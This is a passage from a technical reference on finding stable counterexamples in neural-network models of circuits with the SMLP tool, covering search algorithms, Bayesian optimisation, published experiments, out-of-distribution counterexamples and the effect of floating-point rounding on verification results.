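In the example network, unstable candidates can lie only on the spike, which is 0.1 wide, or in the two strips at the ends of the plateau, each 0.5 wide. Candidates are more than 0.01 apart, so at most 10 fit on the spike and 50 in each strip. The search therefore ends after at most 110 refutations, whichever points the solver picks.

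With δ = 0, the search can go on forever even though stable counterexamples exist. Suppose the solver proposes 6, then 6.08, 6.12, 6.14 and so on, halving the distance to 6.16 each time, and refutes every candidate with the left end of its region. Each exclusion stops at the candidate it came from, so the next candidate is always allowed. The candidates never pass 6.16, so they never reach the stable counterexamples, which begin at about 6.167.

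A smaller δ makes the search miss fewer borderline cases but raises the limit on how many candidates it could try. The limit also grows quickly with the number of knobs. At δ = 0.01, one knob between 0 and 10 allows at most 1,000 candidates, and two such knobs allow at most a million. Actual searches tend to try far fewer because each exclusion removes a box at least 2r wide in every direction, except where the box extends beyond the permitted range.

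### Searches with free inputs

In 2020, Brauße and colleagues looked for knob settings that satisfy a condition for all legal inputs, whereas a stable counterexample needs only one input. Treating the input as an additional knob with its own region lets the algorithm cover both cases. When the condition must hold for all inputs, this region is the whole input range, as in the encoding used for the 2020 experiments. For a stable counterexample, the region contains only the value x*.

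This makes exclusions weaker. If the assertion holds at the setting q with input x*, it may still fail at q with another input, so the refuting point doesn't rule out candidates with that other input. Without δ, the exclusion would apply to only a single value of x. The tolerance therefore has to widen the exclusion over inputs too, so that it covers candidates whose centre is within r + δ of q and whose input is within δ of x*. A later candidate then differs from each earlier one by more than δ in either the knobs or the inputs, and the proof of termination still works.

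The second small network above, whose output is the distance between p and x, shows why this search can be slow. The assertion requires an output of at least 0.5, and at r = 1 there is no stable counterexample. Suppose the solver proposes p = 5 and x = 5 and finds the refuting point p = 5.5. With δ = 0.01, it may exclude knob settings from 4.49 to 6.51, but only for inputs from 4.99 to 5.01. The search must cover inputs from 0 to 10, which takes at least 500 such slices. A search for a setting that works for all inputs can exclude settings regardless of x, so the two searches may take very different amounts of time on the same network.

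### Query mode and certify mode

SMLP's query mode searches for a stable witness, which corresponds to the whole loop. Certify mode takes a point the engineer already has, perhaps from a simulation or an ordinary counterexample search, and checks whether it is a stable witness. It therefore needs only the region check in step 2 and a check that the point itself is permitted.

On the example network with r = 0.5, certification would succeed for 7 and fail for 8. After failing at 8, the tool would not find the stable counterexample at 7.8, 0.2 away, because certify mode does not look for other centres. An engineer can use certify mode to check whether a particular failure is robust, but needs query mode to find out whether the model has any robust failure.

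SMLP does not depend on one solver, because every step is an ordinary query. In the tool paper, Brauße and colleagues report that they have tried Z3, Yices, CVC5, MathSAT and ksmt, a solver for nonlinear constraints. They also plan to support ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and solvers built specifically for networks. They now distribute SMLP as a Python package as well, and its description lists optimisation, verification, synthesis, exploration and root-cause analysis as modes. The repository's summary also lists querying and certifying, and describes support for tree-based and polynomial models as well as neural networks.

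### Maximising the worst value in the region

The search so far asks only whether the assertion fails throughout some region. An engineer might also want to know how badly it can fail throughout a region. Brauße, Khasidashvili and Korovin (2022), in *Combining Constraint Solving and Bayesian Techniques for System Optimization*, treat this kind of question as a *max-min* problem. For a function f, they look for the centre p that achieves

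max over p of ( min over all p′ with θ(p, p′) of f(p′) ).

The inner minimum is the lowest value of f in the region around p, and the outer maximum selects the centre p for which this value is highest. To apply the method to counterexamples, let f be the amount by which the model exceeds its limit (N(p) − 1 in the example). The inner minimum is then the smallest violation in the region, called the *margin*, m. The method therefore finds the stable counterexample with the largest margin.

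GearSAT-δ can check whether, for a fixed number T, there is a centre whose region never falls below T. A positive answer makes T a lower bound on the optimum, and a negative answer makes it an upper bound, up to the tolerance δ. The optimising algorithm first looks for one bound of each kind, then repeatedly tests their midpoint until the bounds differ by at most a chosen accuracy ε.

On the example network with r = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, one can run this search on the output N itself:

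- T = 1 succeeds, for instance at 7.
- T = 2 fails, because only the peak of the spike reaches 2 and its region contains lower values.
- T = 1.5 succeeds at 7, where the plateau fills the whole region.
- T = 1.75, 1.625, 1.5625 and 1.53125 all fail, since only the spike reaches these values.

The search stops with a lower bound of 1.5 and an upper bound of 1.53125. The margin of the counterexample at 7 is therefore 0.5, and no region of this size has a margin greater than 0.53125, again up to δ. The region around 6.2 is also stable, but its margin is only 0.05 because the output falls to 1.05 at its left end.

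### Adding Bayesian optimisation

A max-min search needs many solver queries, and each may take a long time. In the 2022 paper, Brauße and colleagues therefore add *Bayesian optimisation*, a statistical method for finding high or low values of a function from few evaluations. It fits a probabilistic model to the values seen so far and uses it to choose the next point to evaluate. The method often finds good points quickly but cannot prove that no better one exists.

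The combined algorithm, GearOPT-δ-BO, uses Bayesian optimization in two places. It searches for candidates where f is high, and for refuting points where f is low inside a candidate's region. In both cases, a single evaluation of f confirms that a suggested point has the required value. If the Bayesian search finds nothing after a set number of attempts, the SMT solver either finds a point or proves that there is none. Every claim that a region contains no refuting point, or that no candidates remain, therefore comes from the solver, so the proof of correctness for GearSAT-δ carries over to the combined algorithm.

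Most Bayesian optimisers cannot take the exclusions as constraints, so on their own they would keep returning to a high but unstable peak. GearOPT-δ-BO prevents this by reporting a false value to the optimiser. For example, after the algorithm has used 1.5 to refute the peak of the spike, the optimiser might suggest 1.99, where the output is 1.8. Since the region around 1.99 contains 1.5, where the output is 0, the algorithm records 0 as the value at 1.99. The optimiser's model of the function then no longer has a peak there, and the optimiser searches other parts of the range.

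### Experiments on stable configurations

The published experiments measure stable optimisation, in which a solver looks for settings at which a circuit performs well throughout a region. To falsify an assertion, the solver looks for regions of failure instead. The reported times show that the loop can work on industrial models, but not how long falsification would take. Falsification should be faster in one respect, because it needs one search with a fixed limit rather than a series with rising limits. It may be slower in another, because its exclusions cover only a narrow range of inputs.

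For the 2020 paper, Brauße and colleagues used ten datasets from Intel's Electrical Validation Lab, five for transmitters and five for receivers. The output is an analog signal, scaled to between 0 and 1, that measures the quality of a channel's transmitter or receiver. Each dataset covers two channels with eight bytes each, giving sixteen combinations. The models had five to eight inputs besides the channel and the byte. The networks had two hidden layers, of 14 and 7 neurons. The stability radius was 10% of the value for numerical settings and five clock ticks for a timing setting.

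For each combination, the researchers looked for regions in which the output never fell below a threshold, raising the threshold in steps of 0.05 as far as they could. They collected up to 100 regions at the highest threshold they reached. They discarded any region that contained a training sample whose output was too low, even if the network's own output was high enough there. The paper gives detailed results for two pairs of datasets, s2 and h1. The ranges below cover the sixteen combinations in each dataset.

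| Dataset | Best threshold | Refuting points found | Time for up to 100 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| s2, transmitter | 0.85 to 0.9 | 60 to 1,006 | 42 seconds to 6 minutes |
| s2, receiver | 0.8 to 0.9 | 16 to 3,449 | 4 to 57 minutes |
| h1, transmitter | 0.85 to 0.9 | 42 to 726 | 6 to 96 minutes |
| h1, receiver | 0.8 to 0.9 | 44 to 1,584 | 28 minutes to 7.3 hours |

In 55 of the 64 combinations, the search reached its limit of 100 regions. The fewest it found was one, for a receiver in s2. Each combination took between 233 and 11,211 calls to Z3. The exclusions helped considerably, since Z3 could not solve the quantified version of the same problems.

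The researchers also proved upper limits on the threshold. When the best threshold was below 0.9, they searched at the next step up and found no region. That search considered only centres whose own output was at least 0.05 above the tested threshold, so the proof has a gap of one step. For example, if the best threshold was 0.8, the failed search at 0.85 ruled out regions with a threshold of 0.9 but not all regions with a threshold of 0.85. Many of these proofs took only a minute or two because the solver could show at once that no suitable centre existed.

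### Experiments with Bayesian optimisation

For the 2022 paper, Brauße and colleagues tested six network models of transmitters and receivers from the same laboratory, with an accuracy of 0.05. They ran the optimisation in four versions, with Bayesian optimisation switched on or off separately for candidates and for refuting points. The table gives the best bound on the worst output in the region. Where it lists no time, the run had not finished after two days, and the value is only a lower bound.

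| Model | SMT only | Bayesian search for refuting points | Bayesian search for candidates | Bayesian search for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 (8,353 s) |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 (399 s) | 1.00 (514 s) |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 (1,195 s) | 1.00 (1,107 s) |

The solver alone finished none of the six runs. With Bayesian search for both tasks, three runs finished, the fastest in under nine minutes. According to the paper's text, this combination found the best bound of 1 in every case, but in its table the bound for models 0 and 4 is only 0.95 after two days.

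The improvement seems to come more from letting Bayesian optimisation choose the candidates than from its speed in finding refuting points, although Brauße and colleagues attribute it mainly to that speed. The bounds rose on all six models when Bayesian optimisation chose the candidates. When it was used only to find refuting points, the bound improved on one model, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. On model 3, the Bayesian search in the full combination spent about 2.4 seconds on each refuting point, compared with about 16 seconds for the solver alone.

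On Model 3, the solver alone proposed 2,608 candidates in two days and refuted every one. The full combination needed only 22 candidates, of which it refuted 18, and Z3 certified the other four in about 22 seconds in total. Across the experiments, the Bayesian search took fewer than three attempts on average to refute a candidate from the SMT solver, but about 8.8 to refute one of its own. The solver's candidates are probably easier to refute because the simplex method tends to stop at the edge of the set it is searching, and a point at the edge has refuting points right beside it.

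The Bayesian search slows down as it runs, because the time to update its statistical model grows roughly with the cube of the number of points observed. Brauße and colleagues found this slowdown negligible while the method had produced fewer than about 50 candidates, but beyond that its advantage over the solver soon disappeared. On model 0, the full combination spent about 70,000 seconds on Bayesian searches that produced candidates, while the SMT solver needed only 233 seconds to find the three candidates those searches had missed. The researchers suggest restarting the Bayesian optimiser periodically, though their first trials indicated that the points kept after a restart need careful selection.

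## Why should a stable counterexample fail on the real system too?

A counterexample from the model is useful only if the system fails as well, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, the lookup table behind the collision-avoidance network in the first section did not have the fault the solver found in the network.

In the last section of their manual, Brauße and colleagues argue that stability makes a counterexample more likely to reproduce on the real system, and that the chances rise as the stability region widens. To test a stable counterexample, engineers run the system at settings in that region, with the input at or near x*. One failing test refutes the assertion on the system. The manual supports the claim with a short argument and no experiment, so it helps to work out when the argument holds.

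### Three errors

Three errors can make the system pass a test that the model fails.

- The *setting error* is the difference between the setting the engineers intend and the one the device actually has.
- The *location error* arises when the system has the fault but the network places it at slightly different knob values.
- The *output error* arises when the network places the fault correctly but predicts too high or too low an output.

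A stability radius protects against both the setting error and the location error, because each shifts the tested point relative to the fault in the model. But the two errors share the radius, so if r is 0.5 and the parts can be off by 0.3, only 0.2 remains for the location error. An engineer who sets the radius equal to the tolerance of the parts leaves no room for an inaccurate model. In the tool paper, Brauße and colleagues describe the aim as narrowing the gap between model and system until the design's stability requirements can tolerate it.

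### When the system must fail

Their argument stops short of a condition under which the system is certain to fail. The following one is this reference's own derivation. Take the assertion "the output is at most L" and a stable counterexample p*, x* with radius r and margin m. Write S for the system's output and M for the model's. The engineers apply the input x* and aim for the setting p*, but the knobs end up at p* + a. Suppose that

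S(p* + a, x*) = M(p* + a + b, x*) + c.

Here a is the setting error, b the location error and c the output error. The system must fail the test if

|a| + |b| ≤ r and |c| < m,

provided that p* + a + b is a permitted setting. With several knobs, |a| and |b| stand for the largest deviation of any single knob.

By the triangle inequality, p* + a + b is at most r away from p*, so it lies in the stability region, where the model's output is at least L + m. The system's output differs from the model's output by less than m, so it is above L.

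The same discrepancy often has more than one description. If the system's fault lies 0.2 to the left of the model's, the discrepancy may count as a location error of 0.2 or as a large output error at the tested point. The condition holds if at least one description meets both limits.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the example network, the point 6 is not stable at r = 0.5, but a system with the output N(p + 0.5) still fails there, because N(6.5) = 1.5.

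### Margin against stability

Two hypothetical systems show why both limits matter. The first behaves like the example network with its input shifted by 0.2, so S(p) = N(p + 0.2). The second has an output 0.6 lower than the network's at every input. The assertion is again that the output is at most 1.

| System | Output at 2 (spike) | Output at 7 (plateau) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the network | 2, fails | 1.5, fails |
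| Shifted by 0.2 | 0, passes | 1.5, fails |
| Output 0.6 lower | 1.4, fails | 0.9, passes |

At 2, the shifted system stays within the limit because the spike is narrow. Its spike lies between 1.75 and 1.85, so the fault is real but a test at 2 misses it. At 7, the lower output keeps the system within the limit because the network exceeds it by only 0.5, which is less than the output error of 0.6. At 2, the network exceeds the limit by 1, so the output error alone can't bring the system within it.

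Increasing the radius can reduce the margin. At 2, the margin is 1 for a radius of 0, 0.6 for a radius of 0.02 and 0.2 for a radius of 0.04. At 7, it stays at 0.5 up to a radius of 1, then falls to 0.2 at a radius of 1.2. A wider region therefore may not make reproduction more likely, because a search with a larger radius may return a point with a smaller margin.

An engineer can require a margin by changing the query, for example from N(p) > 1 to N(p) > 1.3. The new search returns only points where the output exceeds the original limit by more than 0.3 throughout the region. At r = 0.5, stable counterexamples then lie between 6.367 and 7.633 instead of between 6.167 and 7.833.

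It is harder to know how much margin to ask for. SMLP reports a model's mean squared error and its R² score, a measure of fit, on training and test data. Both are averages, whereas the condition needs a limit on the error at the tested point. Suppose the real system lacks the spike but otherwise matches the example network. The root-mean-square error over the whole range is then only about 0.16, but the error at 2 is 2. (An error measured by running the network also includes any rounding errors.)

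Other methods look only for a severe violation. Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026), in *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, learn a model of how a machine behaves over time, search it for the input that violates a requirement most strongly, and then run the machine with that input. On the example network, such a search would return the unstable peak of the spike.

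Even so, on benchmarks from a 2024 competition, their method needed orders of magnitude fewer experiments than optimisation methods that do not model the machine's dynamics. A severe counterexample can evidently be enough even if it isn't stable, although their method also retrains the model after each failed test. Kötz and colleagues note that searching a learned model works only while the model stays fairly close to the real system.

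### Testing several settings in the region

The engineers don't have to rely on one test. If a share f of the region fails on the system, then n independent tests at uniformly random settings find at least one failure with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 0.3 and n = 10, the probability that at least one test finds a failure is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If a tenth of the region fails, the probability with ten tests drops to about 65%, and reaching 95% takes 29 tests. If one percent fails, ten tests have less than a 10% chance of finding a failure.

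A wider region helps because it can raise f. Suppose the system has the same fault as the model, but shifted by a distance d along one knob, with no output error. If d is less than 2r, at least a share 1 − d/(2r) of the region still fails. For d = 0.7 and r = 0.5, at least 30% of the region fails, although a test at the centre may pass because the shift is larger than the radius.

Suppose, for example, that the system's output is N(p − 0.7). A test at the stable counterexample, 6.2, gives 0.75 and passes. But the system fails from about 6.37 to the end of the region at 6.7, which is a third of the region, so ten random tests in the region have about a 98% chance of finding a failure.

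With more than one knob, the guaranteed share of the region is the product of the shares for each knob. If r = 0.5 and the displacement is 0.2 along each of six knobs, each share is 0.8, so only 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the region is guaranteed.

If all ten tests pass, the engineers can conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 26% of the region fails, but not that none of it fails. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2021) provides guarantees of this type. Its framework decides, at a confidence the user chooses, whether a property holds on less than a given share of the inputs, and it only needs to run the network.

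In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) test whole regions in a similar way, using a decision tree as the model. The tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts one value for each box, where a negative value means the requirement is predicted to fail. They pick a box with a negative value, simulate the system at random points inside it and count the failures. If there are too few failures, they add the simulations to the data and train a new tree.

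The tree has an advantage over a neural network. It predicts the average over the training runs inside each box, so a negative value means that at least one of those runs failed. A neural network can predict failure throughout a region that contains no training data.

### Regions without training data

The main objection to the argument from stability is that where a network had no training data, nothing keeps its output error below the margin, so the whole stability region may be an artefact. In that case f is 0, and no number of tests in the region will find a failure.

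Brauße and colleagues write that few training points usually lie near the stability region of a solution, so the model is likely to be inaccurate there. They therefore want the engineers to sample the system in that region and, if the failure doesn't appear, retrain the model on the new samples.

The data are so thin because a region's share of the input space shrinks exponentially as knobs are added. A region of radius 0.5 covers up to a tenth of the range of one knob between 0 and 10, but at most a hundred-millionth of the space for eight such knobs. A million evenly spread samples would put an average of at most 0.01 samples in that eight-knob region. The Intel models in the previous section had five to eight inputs besides the channel and the byte. In those experiments, the researchers discarded any region that contained a contradicting training sample, but this check can't rule out a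 region without samples.

Stability helps rule out false violations where the training data are dense. If a network fits its training data well, a false violation can only occur in the gaps between samples. Suppose the engineers trained the example network on measurements at every multiple of 0.3, the grid from the first section. The spike fits between two samples, but requiring stability within a radius of 0.5 rules it out. The plateau can't be a false violation of this kind, because its violating interval contains nine of the measured settings.

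Suppose instead that the engineers took no measurements between 5 and 9. The plateau may then be just as false as the spike, yet it is still stable at r = 0.5. Requiring stability therefore removes false violations narrower than the region, but it cannot remove one that fills a wide gap in the data.

When the data support a stable region well, as with the nine measured settings on the plateau, the failure is probably already in the data, and the engineers hardly need a solver to find it. The solver is most useful for settings far from the data, but the model is least reliable there.

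### Counterexamples outside the data distribution

An ordinary query doesn't restrict a solver to inputs near the training data, and experiments with image networks show how far from that data its counterexamples can be. In *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021) looked for violations in a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They checked twenty properties, such as "if the network classifies a picture as a sneaker, it ranks sandal above shirt". They ran each of three verifiers and four attack algorithms five times on each property. The attack algorithms can find violations but cannot prove that there are none.

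To measure how closely a counterexample resembled real pictures, the researchers trained a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and the other reconstructs the picture from that list. It reconstructs pictures well if they are like those it was trained on, and badly otherwise. The researchers measured the similarity between each counterexample and 100 reconstructions of it, on a scale where 1 means identical.

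The median similarity was below 0.1. The attack algorithms' pictures looked like random noise. The verifiers' pictures contained larger blocks of similar pixels, but no recognisable pattern. Toledo and colleagues also attacked a much larger network, with over 475,000 neurons, that steers a drone from camera images. The similarity of those counterexamples never exceeded 0.11.

These results are only indirect evidence about circuits. The image network is itself the product, so a noise picture that violates a property is a real failure of the network, though a camera is unlikely to produce it. In SMLP, the network is a model of a circuit. Most combinations of pixels are meaningless, but a circuit can have any setting in its permitted range, so it may fail at one that was never sampled. The experiments show that solvers find counterexamples unlike the data, but they don't measure how often a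 circuit fails where a solver finds a counterexample.

### Restricting the search to realistic inputs

Toledo and colleagues also tried to keep the search near the data. They took the half of an autoencoder that turns short lists of numbers into pictures, called the *decoder*, and put it in front of the network under test. The solver then chooses the list z instead of the pixels. If D is the decoder and N the network, the query becomes

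is there a z, with every entry between −c and c, such that N(D(z)) violates the property?

The limit c determines how unusual a picture may be. The decoder is a neural network, so it can be joined with the network being verified into one longer network that existing tools can search.

On the clothing network, the median similarity rose from below 0.1 to above 0.6, and most of the counterexamples somewhat resembled boots, trousers or other training images. There were also fewer counterexamples, with the most successful attack finding 71 violations in its 100 runs, compared with 85 without the decoder. One verifier, nnenum, proved 25 problems on the restricted inputs, although no verifier had proved any on the full input space.

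On the drone network, the unrestricted attack found violations in all 50 runs. It found 28 with a decoder and only 9 with another type of image generator. Their similarity was at least 0.42.

Finding fewer violations is an improvement only if the missing ones were unrealistic. Toledo and colleagues argue that if a property fails only without the decoder, the violation is probably unrealistic. But a decoder may be unable to produce some realistic pictures. The decoder used to compare all seven tools had just 24 neurons in its hidden layer and built each picture from two numbers, because the verifiers could not handle much more. The researchers call for further work on whether such models represent the data faithfully, and they list their similarity score as a possible weakness because it depends on what another autoencoder has learned.

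*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) lets the user specify more precisely how typical the inputs must be. It uses a *flow model*, an invertible network that converts a simple probability distribution into that of the data. The user can then restrict the search to, say, the most typical one percent of inputs. The model is piecewise linear, so an SMT-based solver can handle it exactly.

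They tested this on small pictures of handwritten digits. The property required a classifier to be confident whenever it recognised a particular digit. The solver Marabou returned noise without the flow model, but with it the counterexamples for 7 and 8 looked like those digits. Proofs took longer as the set of allowed inputs grew. Marabou reached its limit of 200 seconds on a problem that ERAN, a tool that uses approximations and returns no counterexamples, proved in 20 milliseconds.

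Most image generators end in a sigmoid or a similar curve, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), so the encoding problem from the first section applies here too. Toledo and colleagues had to replace the sigmoid with an approximation made of ReLUs before all three verifiers could run.

The approach has since become a standard test problem. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) connects a road-image generator to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The solver searches over five numbers: the requested distance and four values that control the surroundings.

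A circuit with a few knobs doesn't need a generator. SMLP accepts extra constraints on the knobs, so an engineer could require the centre of the region to be within a set distance of a measured setting. If the data for the example network had a gap between 5 and 9, a maximum distance of 1 would exclude every counterexample that is stable at r = 0.5. This would prevent a wasted test if the plateau were an artefact, but would hide a real fault if the circuit did fail there.

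## Does the running network agree with the solver?

The running network usually agrees with the solver, unless the violation is very small. A solver treats the network as a mathematical function, but a computer that runs the network rounds almost every intermediate result. If the solver finds a violation of 0.0000002, rounding can remove it, so that an engineer who runs the network on that input sees the assertion hold.

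When the network is itself the product, like the collision-avoidance network in the first section, a counterexample is real only if the running network agrees with the solver. If it instead stands in for a circuit, rounding is normally a small part of the output error described in the previous section, but it still matters because an engineer will probably run the network at the returned point before booking time on a test bench.

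### Exact and floating-point arithmetic

An SMT solver can store every number as a fraction, such as 19/10 for 1.9, and never round. Brauße and colleagues note that this gives exact results but takes more computing time. Most verifiers built for neural networks, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, use floating-point arithmetic instead. They handle much larger networks, but their rounding errors can accumulate quickly.

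Floating-point arithmetic keeps a fixed number of binary digits, stored in 23 bits in single precision and 52 in double precision. Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that neither can represent 0.1 exactly. Neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.00000012 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.0000038 apart between 32 and 64. The computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can store, so (a + b) + c may differ from a + (b + c). Processors and software libraries add in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines.

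A solver could in principle model the rounded operations. But according to Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), the SMT solvers then used for neural networks all relied on inexact floating-point arithmetic for speed.

### A violation of 0.0000002

Take the example network and the point p = 1.95000001, just inside the left edge of the spike. Only the first neuron is active there, so the exact output is

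20 × (1.95000001 − 1.9) = 20 × 0.05000001 = 1.0000002.

The simplex method tends to stop at such edges, so a solver could well return a point like this.

Single precision rounds 1.95000001 to about 1.95000005 and 1.9 to about 1.89999998. The rounded values differ by about 0.05000007, and multiplying by 20 gives 1.0000014. The violation remains, but it is seven times too large.

A program could also compute 20p − 38, which is the same function on this stretch. Jia and Rinard report that verifiers typically merge always-active neurons into the next layer this way to save time. With the stored value of p, 20p is 39.00000095. The nearest single-precision numbers are 39 and about 39.0000038, so the computer rounds the product to 39. Subtracting 38 leaves exactly 1, and the assertion holds.

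Many processors can also multiply and add in one fused operation that rounds only once, at the end. The intermediate 39.00000095 is then not rounded before the addition, so the result exceeds 1.

| Computation at p = 1.95000001 | Output | N(p) ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.0000002 | fails |
| 20(p − 1.9), single precision | 1.0000014 | fails |
| 20p − 38, single precision | 1 | holds |
| 20p − 38, single precision, fused | 1.00000095 | fails |
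| Either formula, double precision | 1.0000002 | fails |

Rounding can also create a violation. At p = 1.94999999 the exact output is 0.9999998, so the assertion holds. But single precision stores this p as the same number as before, and the first formula again gives 1.0000014.

Double precision would give the correct result in both cases, but the solver can return a point so close to the edge that the violation is too small to detect even in double precision.

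At p = 7, rounding error is too small to change the result. The network's output in single precision is 1.5, or about 1.5000019 with fused operations. The margin of 0.5 is about 260,000 times as large as the 0.0000019 error.

### Proofs that the running network contradicts

Floating-point rounding in the solver or the running network can also undermine a proof that a region contains no counterexample. The best evidence comes from robustness proofs for image classifiers.

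Jia and Rinard trained two small robust networks, one on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs. They checked the networks with MIPVerify, which turns verification into an optimisation problem and passes it to Gurobi, a solver that computes in double precision. MIPVerify is *complete*, so in theory it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Jia and Rinard then ran each network with five implementations available in PyTorch for its image-filtering layers, two on a CPU and three on a GPU.

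In one experiment, changing one pixel by at most a millionth made the outputs fluctuate irregularly. No neuron switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the outputs would have changed linearly. The fluctuations therefore came from rounding, and they differed between implementations.

For each of two networks, the researchers took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and adjusted their brightness until the proof only just succeeded. They then ran each network in five implementations and looked for a misclassified image inside the supposedly safe region. They found one in 82 of the 320 cases. In 18 of these, the borderline image from the verifier was misclassified without any further change. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast method for graphics processors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

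The share of 82 in 320 shows that a proof with no margin can be false for the running network. It is not an error rate for ordinary proofs, because the researchers deliberately moved every image to the limit of what the verifier would accept.

The comparison with CROWN supports this. CROWN is an incomplete verifier, which replaces the network with a simpler approximation that contains all its possible outputs, and sometimes cannot decide. It proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the brightness-adjusted ones, all of which MIPVerify reported as robust. The approximation gave CROWN some margin for error but did not guarantee that its proofs were correct. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network by hand for which CROWN's proof was wrong, and found a misclassified image for all five implementations.

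In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also used purpose-built networks. They point out that complete methods are exact only under the assumptions that the network computes with arbitrary precision and that the verifier is reliable. In practice, both the network and the verifier use limited precision. They show that someone can exploit the rounding errors to build a network whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes.

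An exact solver removes the verifier's errors but not the running network's. At p = 1.94999999, for instance, an exact solver would correctly prove that the example network satisfies the assertion, but the single-precision network would still violate it.

The borderline images matter more to an SMLP user than the hand-made networks do, because nobody builds a circuit model to deceive a verifier. The search for a stable counterexample can produce borderline cases without any adversary, because it accepts a region no matter how small the violation is at its edge.

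### How VNN-COMP checks counterexamples

The annual neural-network verification competition, VNN-COMP, has to decide which submitted counterexamples are valid, generally without knowing the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. They use the output they compute themselves and ignore the one the tool reports. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

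*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the organisers found counterexamples that violated the property on one kind of hardware but not on another, a problem they had not discovered in earlier years. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing the output to miss the required violation by up to 0.000001. According to Wu's message to the competitors, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (2025), the tolerance changed the ranking only by swapping the tools in fifth and sixth place.

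The more lenient test hardly changed the ranking, but in the main track it raised the number of wrong answers, summed over all tools, from 62 to 495. Every tool kept the same number of credited counterexamples, while the number of credited proofs fell by 433, which equals the increase in wrong answers. Apparently the tolerance made some additional counterexamples valid, and these counted against every tool that had claimed the property held. SobolBox, which samples the network and does not claim that its positive answers are sound, accounted for 382 of the 433.

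The 2026 rules address this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* explains that a tolerance on the constraints changes the problem, so that one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the relaxed one. The organisers now proceed as follows:

- The input must satisfy its constraints exactly, with no tolerance.
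- They run the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, on an ordinary processor.
- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that claimed a proof.
- If the output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot be used against other tools.

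Under these rules, the point 7 on the example network would be correct. The point 1.95000001 would be correct if the software computed 20(p − 1.9), but would need the tolerance if it computed 20p − 38. The point 1.949996 would also earn full points, although its exact output is 0.99992 and the assertion holds there. The tolerance is a scoring rule, and meeting it is not evidence of a violation.

The organisers acknowledge that the reference run is also subject to rounding. Using a fixed software setup makes the verdict reproducible within the competition, but a borderline case could still get a different verdict on another system. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research on counterexamples that are robust across hardware. A sufficient margin would provide this robustness.

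### How much margin covers rounding

Stability and margin protect against different rounding errors. The computer may change a knob setting slightly when storing it, as it changed 1.95000001 to 1.95000005. Any realistic stability radius covers such a change, but it does not cover rounding of the free input x*, because the definition keeps x* fixed across the region. If x* is a fraction such as 1/3, the running network receives a slightly different value, and only the margin can protect against the effect.

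The margin must also cover errors in computing the network's output. Let E be an upper bound on the difference between the computed and exact outputs anywhere in the stability region, with x* as the computer stores it. By the condition from the previous section, the running network violates the assertion if the stored setting lies in the region and E < m.

A stable counterexample without enough margin can disappear. Suppose the plateau of the example network were only 1.0000002 high instead of 1.5, which one gets by changing the weight 1.5 to 1.0000002. The point 7 would still be stable at r = 0.5. In single precision, the nonzero terms of the output at 7 are

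102 − 200 + 98 + 2.00000048 − 1.00000024.

Adding the terms from left to right gives 1.00000024, so the assertion fails. Adding them from right to left gives 99.00000024 after the 98, which the computer rounds to 99. The final result is then exactly 1, and the assertion holds. The wide region does not help because the violation is equally small at every point on the plateau.

For the original plateau, adding up the largest possible rounding error at each step gives E. In single precision, E is below 0.0001 for every setting between 6.5 and 7.5, whatever the order of the additions, so the margin of 0.5 guarantees a violation. For the same protection in other regions where E is below 0.0001, an engineer can query N(p) > 1.0001 instead of N(p) > 1. An inaccurate model usually calls for a margin much larger than 0.0001, so anyone who has already allowed for the model's output error has probably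 covered rounding as well.

The limit applies only to the arithmetic for which someone derived it. Some chips use bfloat16, a format with so few digits that neighbouring numbers between 128 and 256 are a whole unit apart. If the example network also kept its running sums in that format, adding the terms at p = 7 in the order 98 − 1.5 + 102 + 3 − 200 would give 1, because 198.5 becomes 198 on the way. The entire margin of 0.5 would be gone. (Many chips avoid this by keeping the sums in single precision.)

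Jia and Rinard warn against relying on a fixed safety margin, such as proving robustness for a slightly larger region than needed or requiring a minimum score, because a network can multiply its outputs by ten million, and the rounding errors with them. They recommend building verifiers that account for rounding in their own calculations, and stating which implementations the results hold for. One way to account for rounding is *directed rounding*, which always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so that the true value stays between them. This takes less computation than exact optimisation, but the analysis has to match how the deployed software computes.

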